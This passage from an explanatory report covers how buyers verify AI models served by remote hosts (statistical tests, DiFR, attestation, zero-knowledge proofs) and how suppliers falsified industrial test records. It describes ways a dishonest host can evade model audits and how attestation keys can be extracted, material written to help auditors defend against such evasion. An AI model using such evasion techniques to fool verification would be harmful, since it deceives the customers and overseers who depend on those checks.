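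The measure was cosine similarity, which is high whenever two lists of numbers point in roughly the same direction. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so any two lists of them nearly always score high. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first gives −1, which correctly shows that the patterns are opposite.

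Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* makes this correction, and the average similarity between Solar and GLM falls from 0.95 to about 0.01. Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, scored 0.99 against both before the correction and 0.02 after it. INTELLECT-3, a real fine-tune of GLM, stays at about 1.0. Sionic AI adds that LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002 percent of such a model and can't determine ancestry on their own.

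Upstage had also reused open-source code for running its model, and Digital Today reports that it corrected the licence notice. As in Huawei's case, the reused code did not show where the weights came from. To answer that question, Upstage held a public session in Seoul on 2 January and disclosed the model's training record, evidence of a kind that Huawei had not made public. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute had ended with a public apology by 6 January.

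## Confirming which model a remote service is running

The insurer's model runs on a cloud provider's machines, and the insurer receives only text, so it can't hash the model file or test the weights for ancestry. The provider could run a smaller model or a more heavily quantized copy under the same name, much as a dealer might sell a re-marked chip.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites the high cost of serving large models and the pressure to answer quickly as motives for hosts to substitute smaller or quantized versions. Many customers can't avoid this risk by running the model themselves. Kimi K2, a large open-weight Chinese model, needs at least 16 data-centre GPUs, according to *你花钱买的AI模型，真的是你以为的那个模型吗* (2026) on the Chinese news site 新浪网.

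A host can also serve the right weights incorrectly. Microsoft's Azure got a low benchmark score with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b because some of its servers ran an old version of the serving software. The programmer Simon Willison reports that this version ignored the customer's choice of how long the model should reason and always used the medium setting. Developers make such mistakes with their own models too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks kept the model from choosing its most likely next words. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back.

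### Comparing answers with a reference copy

The most direct test is to send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. If the quantizer's 4-bit file is public, the insurer can run it on a rented machine as the reference. For a closed model, the only reference is usually the developer's own service.

Language models choose words partly at random, so two honest copies give different answers to the same prompt. The tester therefore has to compare many answers from each. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this in four steps:

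1. Send about 25 prompts to both the service and the reference, ten times each, with the same settings.
2. Compare the answers to each prompt in pairs, and count the positions where both have the same character.
3. Calculate whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do.
4. Mix the two sets of answers at random and repeat the calculation many times. If the real difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the service probably behaves differently from the reference.

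The third step measures a distance between the reference *P* and the service *Q*:

*D* = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the reference, *q* and *q*′ are two from the service, *k* counts the matches in a pair, and E is the average over many pairs. Suppose a prompt allows only "Y" or "N", and the reference answers "Y" 90 percent of the time but the service only 70 percent. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two service answers with probability 0.58, and a reference answer and a service answer with probability 0.66. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If the service also answered "Y" 90 percent of the time, the distance would be zero.

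The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. With 250 answers from each side, this test had a median power of 77 percent against changes such as 4-bit quantization and watermarking. It always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except within the Llama family, where its power could fall to about 75 percent.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular host) run by nine companies serving Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity failed every test. One of its endpoints differed from the Llama model it was supposed to serve about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say no provider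 saw the results before publication.

A host can fail the test without having swapped the model, because a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting can also change the answers. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any such changes.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence of substitution concerns unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services they call shadow APIs, which sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't offer it, usually at a discount. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and examined 24 endpoints at three of them.

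The researchers sent each endpoint a set of diagnostic questions and compared its answers with the typical answers of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one sold. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through Google's official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. Other researchers who used these endpoints may have published results about the wrong model.

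Fingerprinting errors are unlikely to explain all eleven mismatches. When the researchers tested endpoints whose real model they knew, the method wrongly flagged 3 percent of those serving the advertised model. At that rate, 24 endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. But four of the eleven matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A host saves no money by making that switch, so those cases look more like careless routing or test errors. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution rather than proof.

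In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten ordinary commercial gateways, which offer many developers' models through one address. They found silent model substitutions, lost conversation history and charges that differed from the published prices. To check for lost history, they told the model a user's preference, changed it later in the conversation, and asked for it again after 25 turns. They did not ask the model for its version, because a gateway can fake the answer by adding a hidden instruction.

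At better-known hosts, most of the differences that have been explained come from settings and software. In August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosts of three open models with its own reference installations. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut off long answers before the model had finished reasoning, and the worst scored half the reference result or less on difficult science questions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent on a test of using software tools, compared with 37 percent for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

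*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from Kimi's developer Moonshot AI, also reports widespread differences between Kimi's hosts and the official service, and traces many odd benchmark scores to wrong settings for how the model chooses words. Moonshot has published its tests so that customers can run them, but the full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A gateway can do some of this testing for its customers. OpenRouter says it plans to benchmark hosts when new open models appear, and to stop sending requests to any that score outside an acceptable range until they fix the problem.

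### Telling substitution from ordinary settings

Sensitive tests flag nearly every host. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked endpoints for random numbers and strings, which models produce with characteristic biases. Their test distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same model, and they attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. 新浪网 reports that Tencent researchers sent 12 questions 50 times each to six outside hosts, and all six differed significantly from the official service. The official service showed no difference when they tested it against itself.

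The insurer needs to know whether the host has swapped the model, so a useful test has to tolerate honest differences in how hosts run it. It should also catch a host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to do both. The tester runs each answer through the reference weights and calculates how surprising it is:

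*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √*V*

For each token, *s*ₜ is the surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference gave it. *H*ₜ is the average surprise at that point under the reference's probabilities, and *V* is the expected variance of the total. An answer from the claimed model should score near 0, while one from another model often scores much higher.

A host's settings tend to shift all the scores together. The tester removes most of this shift by adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, until the scores average zero, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. Before the audit, the tester runs the reference model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations to learn how many such answers an honest host might produce. Even developers change the defaults. One developer's own service applied a penalty for repeating words, and it passed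 the test only because the configurations included such penalties.

Across 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent. The table shows how often 200 requests exposed a partial substitution for Qwen3.8-27B when the tester used ordinary settings.

| Model that answered some requests | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
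| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows concern the same older model. The test usually detected it at 10 percent when an outside host served it, but never when the developer's platform did. Serving settings can therefore hide a substitution as well as create the appearance of one.

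After the company adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same honest configurations, the test had no power to detect a 10 percent substitution with 200 requests. The rank-based test from 2025, which checks where a service's answer ranks against 100 reference answers, had none either. The company adapted both tests itself, and Gao and colleagues designed theirs for a service that has changed for every request. An audit with API-TAIL costs less than 16 cents in requests and takes a few minutes on a GPU, so the insurer could repeat it every week.

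### Hosts that recognise the test

A dishonest host can pass any of these tests by running the real model only for testers. L-3's Chinese supplier did something similar when it chose the 18 chips sent to the laboratory. If an audit always uses the same public questions, the host can keep a list of them and send everything else to the cheaper model. The auditor then receives only the real model's answers, and the test's chance of detecting the substitution falls to its false-alarm rate.

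Keeping the test prompts secret helps only until the host identifies them. An audit is easy to spot if it sends each prompt ten times, as Gao and colleagues do, or asks for strings of random digits. The rank-based test and API-TAIL send each prompt once, and API-TAIL's prompts include ordinary user conversations, which are harder to recognize as tests.

The insurer could also score answers it has already received for real claims. API-TAIL needs only the prompt, the answer and the reference weights, so in principle any past request can serve as a test. The host would then have no special prompts to look for. But the insurer would first have to check how honest configurations score on claims like its own.

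A host could train a cheap model to give the answers a test expects. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite GhostPrint, which demonstrates that fine-tuning can make a weaker model imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one. The Tencent researchers conclude that no method, including their own, can fully solve the problem of hosts that recognise audits if it uses only a service's answers.

### Re-running a sample of requests

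A verifier can check individual answers by repeating the calculation, with some cooperation from the host. The verifier picks requests at random after the host has answered, so the formula for sampling chips from a large lot applies. If each check is decisive, 29 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching a host that cheats on 10 percent of requests. If the host cheats on only 1 percent, the same chance requires 299 checks.

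Confirming which model a service is running is difficult because even an honest service often gives different answers to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of that batch changes the order in which the server adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks. Every later word may then change too.

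#### Checking the words

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, gets around this by checking one token at a time. The customer and the host agree on a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total:

total for token *i* = ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is noise that depends only on the seed. The verifier runs the host's finished answer through the reference model, recreates the noise and works out which token should have been selected at each position. If the host returned a different token, the verifier records how far that token's score, with noise included, was below the correct token's.

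Say the scores for "claim" and "case" are 5.0 and 4.8, the noise values are 0.1 and 0.5, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 5.1 and 5.3, so the answer should contain "case". If it contains "claim" instead, the gap is 0.2. A gap of 0.001 would probably come from rounding, but many large gaps suggest a different model or different settings.

In tests with the same software and hardware on both sides, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method detected 4-bit quantization of a model sold at 16 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output (AUC above 0.999). Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The host does no extra computation, and verifying an answer takes less computation than generating it, because a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can generate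 one.

The insurer can use a version of this without the host's agreement by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise, and comparing the answers with those from its own copy of the model. Those requests might stand out from its normal traffic. If the host won't accept a seed, the verifier can measure how likely the answers are under the reference model. That takes 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect quantization, and a host can defeat it by adjusting the quantized model's temperature until the average likelihood looks right. Token-DiFR still detected the quantization when the researchers tried this.

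#### Checking the internal values

Other methods have the host send a short record of the model's activations, the internal values it computes while producing each answer. In TOPLOC, the host records the 128 largest values in the final layer, and the verifier recalculates them from the text and compares the two sets. TOPLOC uses one error threshold for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues found too loose to detect quantization.

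Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the full list of values *a* by a random matrix *P* to get a much shorter list, *f* = *Pa*. Both sides use the same *P*, and the verifier measures the distance between the host's short list and its own. The method could detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens, and it required sending 25 to 75 percent less data than earlier methods.

A host could also defeat activation records by producing the answer with any model, or by hand, then running the correct model over the finished text and sending the resulting valid values. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a host gains nothing this way because it still has to run the expensive model. But by their own figures, processing a text is much faster than generating it, so the host might still save some money.

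#### Deterministic inference

A host can remove the rounding problem by using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The verifier can then repeat a request and require an exact match, as when re-deriving a quantized file. This works only if both sides use the same model, software and type of GPU, but large hosts often run several types.

When the verifier's hardware differs from the service's, the verifier has to accept a wider range of results. In one such test, Token-DiFR with its standard scoring could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, though it still detected 4-bit quantization. An exact match on one short answer is weak evidence that the model is the expected one, because a slightly altered model often produces the same words.

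All these checks must be run by someone who has the weights, which for a closed model means the developer or an auditor it trusts. *IMMACULATE* (2026) aims to let an outside auditor detect model substitution and undeclared quantization without learning the model's weights or design. It uses cryptographic checks on the computation, and its guarantee covers only dishonest hosts that cheat on at least 10 percent of requests.

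### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment can attest a running service as well as a training run, and nobody has to repeat the calculation. For a model on a GPU, the check could work like this:

1. The insurer's program sends a fresh random number, so the host can't reuse an old statement.
2. The main processor hashes the software that it loaded into the protected area. This hash is called the measurement.
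3. The GPU reports its own firmware and security settings, and signs the report with a key that its manufacturer installed.
4. The serving program hashes the weights as it loads them.
5. The processor signs a statement with the measurement, the random number, the hash of the weights and a new public key for the connection.
6. The insurer's program checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers, that nobody has revoked the keys, and that the measurement and the hash are the expected ones. It then encrypts its request with the new public key.

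The fourth step matters because weights usually load after the processor has taken its measurement, so a statement that covers only the software would be the same for the genuine model and a cheaper one. The insurer relies on the measured program to hash the right file and then use that same file, so somebody needs to read the program's code. If the weights' hash matches the one in the supplier's signed manifest, the insurer can connect the running model to the release it approved.

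The last step ensures that the request goes to the machine that made the statement. Otherwise the host could attest a machine running the promised model and send the insurer's claims to another.

Protected mode slows the service somewhat, mainly because the machine encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU. In 2024 benchmarks on NVIDIA's H100, the slowdown was below about 7 percent for typical language-model requests and close to zero for the largest models. Running every request twice would add far more overhead.

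#### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a draft standard that uses attestation to control who can decrypt a model. It is meant for developers whose customers run confidential models on their own machines. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a manifest that identifies them and lists the measurements of approved serving programs. A separate service, the key broker, holds the decryption key.

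*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The serving program requests a single-use challenge from the broker, and the hardware signs a statement containing the challenge, the measurement and a key for the connection. The broker checks this statement and sends the decryption key only if the measurement is on the list, in a form that only the attested program can open.

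The public demonstration shows only that this decision logic works. It runs in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence in place of a chip's signature and a placeholder in place of the key. The broker released the placeholder when given the approved measurement and withheld it when the measurement was changed. The standard's 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

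The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, acknowledges that an approved measurement does not make the software safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting the weights, an attested copy will have it too. The standard also protects the developer more directly than the insurer. It can keep an unapproved program from decrypting the model, but the insurer would still need its own statement from the machine answering its requests.

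#### Physical attacks

Attestation depends on the signing keys staying inside the chips. In October 2025, academic researchers published several attacks that placed cheap devices between a server's processor and its memory. One, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from recent Intel processors. With such a key, an attacker can sign a statement that an approved program is running in protected hardware when it isn't. TEE.fail also used the extracted keys to get around NVIDIA's protection for GPU workloads.

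Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access fall outside what these products are designed to resist. The insurer is therefore exposed to such attacks, because the host it wants to check owns the machines and can open them. The risk seems lower with a large cloud company than with an unknown reseller, because an attacker would need access to a guarded data centre and the company has a reputation to lose. Pogorelec notes that the WCM can't solve this either, since a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

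### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Zero-knowledge proofs can verify a model's answers as well as a training run, and would remove the need to trust the hardware. The host publishes a commitment to its weights and sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The customer can check the proof without having the weights, so the method also works for closed models. If the developer has published the same commitment, the customer knows that the host is using the developer's model.

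Producing the proofs still takes far too long for everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B, a model slightly smaller than the insurer's. At that speed, proving a 400-token claims summary would take about 12 days. Another system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitment.

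Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, assuming a separate proof for every token. Since a model can process a finished text in one pass, a host might need only one proof per answer, which would take about 13 minutes at zkLLM's speed. Proving the answer for every claim would still take too long, but the insurer could ask for proofs of 29 randomly chosen answers, which would take the host about six and a half hours.

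## Falsified test records and the limits of supplier audits

Most of the checks described so far establish which chip or model a buyer has received. They don't help if the supplier delivers the product it named but lies about how it performed. The World Nuclear Association's *Countering Counterfeit, Fraudulent and Suspect Items in the Nuclear Supply Chain* (2019) defines a counterfeit as an item that imitates another company's product without permission. Its wider category of fraudulent items includes genuine products sold with false test certificates. Quality fraud here means that the true maker of a product lies about its performance.

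Proof of origin can't expose quality fraud, because the stated origin is true. A steel casting can come straight from the foundry with complete records even though the foundry's laboratory changed a failing result to a passing one. US defence rules keep out counterfeit chips by directing contractors to the original manufacturer first, but the contractors still rely on the manufacturer's own tests. Similarly, a valid signature on a model's evaluation report doesn't prove that the scores are true.

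### Two lost satellites

In 2009 and 2011, NASA lost two science satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory and Glory. On both launches, the fairing, a shell that protects the satellite on its way through the atmosphere, failed to separate from the Taurus XL rocket. The first inquiries found no technical root cause, but several years later NASA traced both failures to aluminium in the joint that should have split the fairing open. The aluminium came from Sapa Profiles, a manufacturer in Oregon, which had given the rocket's maker false certifications. NASA put the loss at more than $700 million.

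Sapa was supposed to run tensile tests, in which a machine stretches a metal sample until it breaks and measures the force. According to the Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*, Sapa's staff falsified the results for 19 years. From about 1996 to 2006, a plant manager led a scheme to change failing numbers by hand, and staff typed the new numbers onto customers' certificates. From about 2002 to 2015, the testing laboratory's supervisor led a second scheme to alter results in the company's computers. The supervisor also told employees to run the machines too fast and to cut samples in ways that broke the test standard.

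The false results spared Sapa the cost of scrapping metal and helped employees earn bonuses that depended partly on output. *United States of America v. Hydro Extrusion USA, LLC* (2019), the Department of Justice's charge against Sapa's parent company, refers to thousands of altered results and hundreds of customers who received false certifications.

NASA's technical investigation led to a criminal one, and in September 2015 the agency suspended Sapa from government contracts. Sapa publicly admitted the falsification that November (S&P Global, 2015). The two companies later agreed to pay $46 million, about a fifteenth of what NASA says it lost. Sapa disputes that its aluminium caused the launch failures, and the settlement did not resolve that dispute.

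### Thirty-two years of submarine steel

Bradken, which owns a foundry in Tacoma, was the US Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines. From 1985 to 2017, the foundry's director of metallurgy changed failing strength and toughness test results to passing ones. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports falsified results for more than 240 batches, about half of those the foundry made for the Navy. The steel was destined for 30 submarines.

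The Department of Energy's *Falsified Test Results for Components that have Potential Safety Implications* (2022) notes that Bradken was one of very few US companies with a certificate from ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, to supply cast material to the nuclear industry. Lloyd's Register, a classification and inspection body, included Bradken on its 2019 list of approved manufacturers, two years after the fraud had come to light inside the company. The Department of Energy thought routine inspections would probably have missed the bad steel. Some of the falsified results came from impact tests, which destroy a sample to measure how brittle the metal is, and an inspector can't see brittleness by looking at a finished casting.

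A new laboratory manager exposed the fraud in May 2017. According to The Maritime Executive's *Metallurgist Pleads Guilty to Faking Tests on U.S. Nuclear-Sub Steel* (2021), the manager noticed that someone had systematically altered the test cards, then found two sets of books, one with accurate results and one with the results reported to customers. Bradken told the Navy at once but played down the evidence of fraud. According to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the company admitted that its misleading statements hindered the Navy's investigation.

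By February 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million, more than the settlement, on assessing the risk to its submarines, including 50,000 hours of engineering work. Removing production bonuses might have weakened the motive at Sapa, but it would not necessarily have prevented the metallurgist's offence, which the judge called "a crime of pride and ego".

Records of origin became useful once the fraud was known. The Department of Energy asked its sites to find out within 90 days whether they had bought Bradken parts. The foundry had previously traded as Atlas and AmeriCast, and it sold much of its material through distributors, so a site could own an affected valve without ever receiving an invoice from Bradken.

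### Kobe Steel and Mitsubishi Electric

The falsification spread across many plants at two large Japanese manufacturers. Kobe Steel (2018) reported that staff had altered inspection data for substandard products and invented data for products that nobody had measured. The materials included aluminium for cars and aircraft and copper tubes for air conditioners. By March 2018 the company had identified 688 affected customers. The World Nuclear Association says the practice went back about 50 years but the false data did not cause safety problems.

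Kobe Steel found the cases when it reviewed a year of its own shipments in 2017, but some of its leaders had known for longer. Two executive officers had learned of the falsification while working at the plants and had not reported it to their superior. Two former executives had taken part before they were promoted. Another found out in April 2017 and decided to phase out the substandard products. The company had internal audits but later judged them not extensive enough. Bloomberg's *Kobe Steel Chief Quits as Report Finds New Misconduct Cases* (2018) gives the company's estimate of the cost in lost sales, compensation and legal fees as about 10 billion yen ($94 million).

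UL, a product-safety certifier, approved Mitsubishi Electric's electromagnetic switches with parts made from a particular resin. In its *Update on investigation into improper quality control practices* (2021), the company acknowledged that it used a different resin in about 2.19 million units between 2013 and 2021, and hid such discrepancies at UL's regular inspections by presenting false diagrams and other material. UL's certification of the switches ended in May 2021.

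Another Mitsubishi Electric plant, which made air conditioners for trains, tested their cooling at normal factory temperature instead of the temperature specified in the Japanese standard. Staff had written programs that produced the inspection records automatically. Up to 73,986 units went to 93 customers.

Mitsubishi Electric then had outside lawyers investigate all 22 of its Japanese sites. They sent a questionnaire to 55,302 employees, and 93 percent responded. From the answers, interviews and other tips, they identified 2,362 matters to investigate. The company's *Update on Investigation into Improper Quality Control Practices* (2022) reports 197 confirmed cases at 17 sites. The company classed 112 as intentional, 62 of them with management involved, and the other 85 as negligence. In many of the intentional cases, staff had skipped or changed a test because they believed the product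 was good enough without it. The company planned to spend more than 30 billion yen over two years on better quality systems.

### Forged and copied laboratory reports

A buyer who doesn't trust the manufacturer's tests can ask for a report from an independent laboratory, but that report can also be false. Heinichen's *When Documentation Becomes THE Risk* describes a case investigated by ERAI, the reporting service for suspect electronic parts. A contract manufacturer bought components from an independent distributor in China. The distributor said it had sent them to an outside laboratory for testing, and it supplied the reports, which the manufacturer passed on to its customers.

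The laboratory later told ERAI that it had never tested the parts and that the reports were counterfeit. ERAI issued an alert against the contract manufacturer, which said it had relied entirely on the distributor. Heinichen compares this reliance to passing on parts without looking at them, and advises buyers to ask the laboratory whether it did the tests and whether their copy of the report is complete. Otherwise, a seller could remove the page with the failed test from a genuine report.

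Calling the laboratory to confirm a test report doesn't help if the laboratory itself falsified it. In the United States, most electronic devices must be tested at a laboratory recognised by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before sale. The FCC's *In Latest 'Bad Labs' Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) reports that 33 device authorisations apparently relied on identical reports from one Chinese laboratory, SLG-CPC, often for wholly different products. Three of the device numbers appear twice in the FCC's list, so there may be only 30 devices. SLG-CPC admitted submitting falsified reports and blamed poor review by its staff. In June 2026 the FCC began proceedings to withdraw its recognition of the laboratory.

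The FCC listed the devices in 14 groups of two to five, presumably grouping those whose test reports matched. It could find the copies because it held reports on many companies' products, while a buyer with one device and one report would have had nothing to compare the report with.

If laboratories signed their reports digitally, buyers could have detected the forgery in ERAI's case, but SLG-CPC could have signed its copied reports too.

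### What a supplier audit examines

Many buyers try to reduce these risks by auditing their suppliers. AISC (2009), the US steel construction institute, says that such audits are meant to detect whether a company carries out its defined processes well. A typical audit goes roughly like this:

1. The customer or a certification body agrees a date with the supplier.
2. The auditor reads the supplier's procedures for testing products, calibrating instruments and dealing with failures.
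3. The auditor picks some past orders and compares the test records with the certificates.
4. Laboratory staff carry out a test while the auditor watches.
5. The auditor lists any shortcomings, and the supplier corrects them.

A supplier audit can uncover an uncalibrated machine or a missing procedure. It is much less effective against someone who falsifies results, because the auditor mostly sees what the supplier chooses to show.

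In the third step, an auditor who picked five of Bradken's Navy batches at random would have had a 97 percent chance of including at least one with false results, since about half of the batches had them (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). But the altered test card would have matched the certificate, because the metallurgist had falsified the result before it reached the customer. Picking more batches would not have helped unless the auditor noticed the alterations or found the second set of books.

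When few records are false, an auditor who checks only a sample may not pick any of them. South Korean investigators checked 2,699 domestic reports meant to show that nuclear power plant equipment was fit for use, and found that 62, or 2.3 percent, were false. At that rate, an auditor would need to pick 129 reports at random for a 95 percent chance of including a false one, and would still have to recognise it. The investigation followed the discovery of forged certificates and false cable tests at the country's nuclear plants. According to the World Nuclear Association, the plants had to replace more than 7,500 parts at an extra cost of about $90 million.

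A witnessed test shows that a laboratory can do the test properly, but not how it tests on other days. Sapa's staff could presumably have done a proper test with an auditor in the room. Advance notice makes audits weaker still because the supplier can prepare. Surprise visits would help with that, but not with false documents prepared in advance, such as Mitsubishi Electric's diagrams.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

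An auditor may also notice a problem and leave it out of the report. The best evidence comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules already limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and made plants change auditors after three years. The regulator could also ban auditors who filed false reports.

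Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. The new system had four parts:

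- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat measurements.

For each pollutant, the researchers scored the auditor's reading *a* against the repeat measurement *b*:

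Δ = (*a* − *b*) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the repeat measurements. If an auditor reports 140, the engineers measure 200 and σ is 100, the score is −0.6. The researchers averaged the scores across pollutants, so random errors tended to cancel out but consistent under-reporting did not. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

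Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59 percent exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
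| Excess of passing readings in audits over repeat measurements, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false passes by about 80 percent. Better auditors don't seem to explain the result, because audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. Those plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

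Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so they can't say how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the higher fee. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency, and if nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. Some false reporting continued under the new system.

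The experiment concerned pollution in one Indian state, and results might differ for steel or software. But the conflict of interest it addressed is common and would also arise if an AI developer hired its own evaluator. The old rule requiring plants to change auditors every three years did not remove the conflict, because each plant still chose its next auditor.

### Controls that exposed or reduced false records

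Only the Gujarat example has a comparison group. The industrial cases show what exposed particular frauds, but not how many similar frauds remain hidden.

#### Retesting by the buyer

The system that worked in Gujarat included repeat measurements of only a fifth of the readings. A buyer can similarly retest a random sample of deliveries. NASA does some of its own testing but says it can't retest every component, which is why it pays suppliers to test and certify them. A retest has to measure the property that the supplier might have falsified. For Bradken's steel, that would have meant having an independent laboratory break samples from the same batches as the castings. If steel that had failed once usually failed again, retesting a handful of batches would probably have exposed the fraud, which lasted 32 years.

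#### Reports and raw data from the source

Buyers can guard against the kind of forgery in ERAI's case by getting reports directly from the laboratory. To catch a dishonest laboratory, they need its raw data or copies of its other reports. Sapa's customers received typed certificates, which didn't show that someone had changed a number by hand, though the handwritten sheets might have.

After the scandals, Sapa automated its tensile tests, and Kobe Steel promised to record test data automatically and, where possible, to stop leaving data entry to one person. Automation makes casual changes harder, but computer records can still be false. Sapa's laboratory supervisor altered results in a computer system, and Mitsubishi Electric's programs produced false records automatically. The instrument's original output has to go somewhere that laboratory staff can't edit, and someone outside the laboratory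 has to compare it with the certificates.

#### Employees who report problems

At Bradken and Mitsubishi Electric, employees supplied the evidence that outside certifiers had missed. The World Nuclear Association says that frauds at several nuclear suppliers were discovered because someone told senior managers or a regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends protecting and rewarding such whistleblowers, alongside supplier audits and independent testing.

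New staff may be more likely to speak up. Bradken's fraud ended within months of a new manager taking over the laboratory, according to The Maritime Executive, and Kobe Steel now plans to rotate quality staff between divisions. Mitsubishi Electric blamed part of its trouble on a culture that discouraged employees from raising problems, yet thousands of them responded when outside lawyers questioned them. A customer can't easily survey its supplier's employees, but it can give them a way to report false results to it directly, and require the supplier by contract not to punish anyone who does.

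## Making an evaluation report checkable

Sapa's customers received a typed number and could not see how the laboratory had arrived at it. The insurer is in much the same position with the evaluation report that came with its model. Suppose the report gives a score of 92 percent on 1,000 questions about insurance claims. That score can mislead the insurer even if nobody has lied, because it depends on which file the evaluator tested, with which settings and in how many attempts.

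### How a report can mislead

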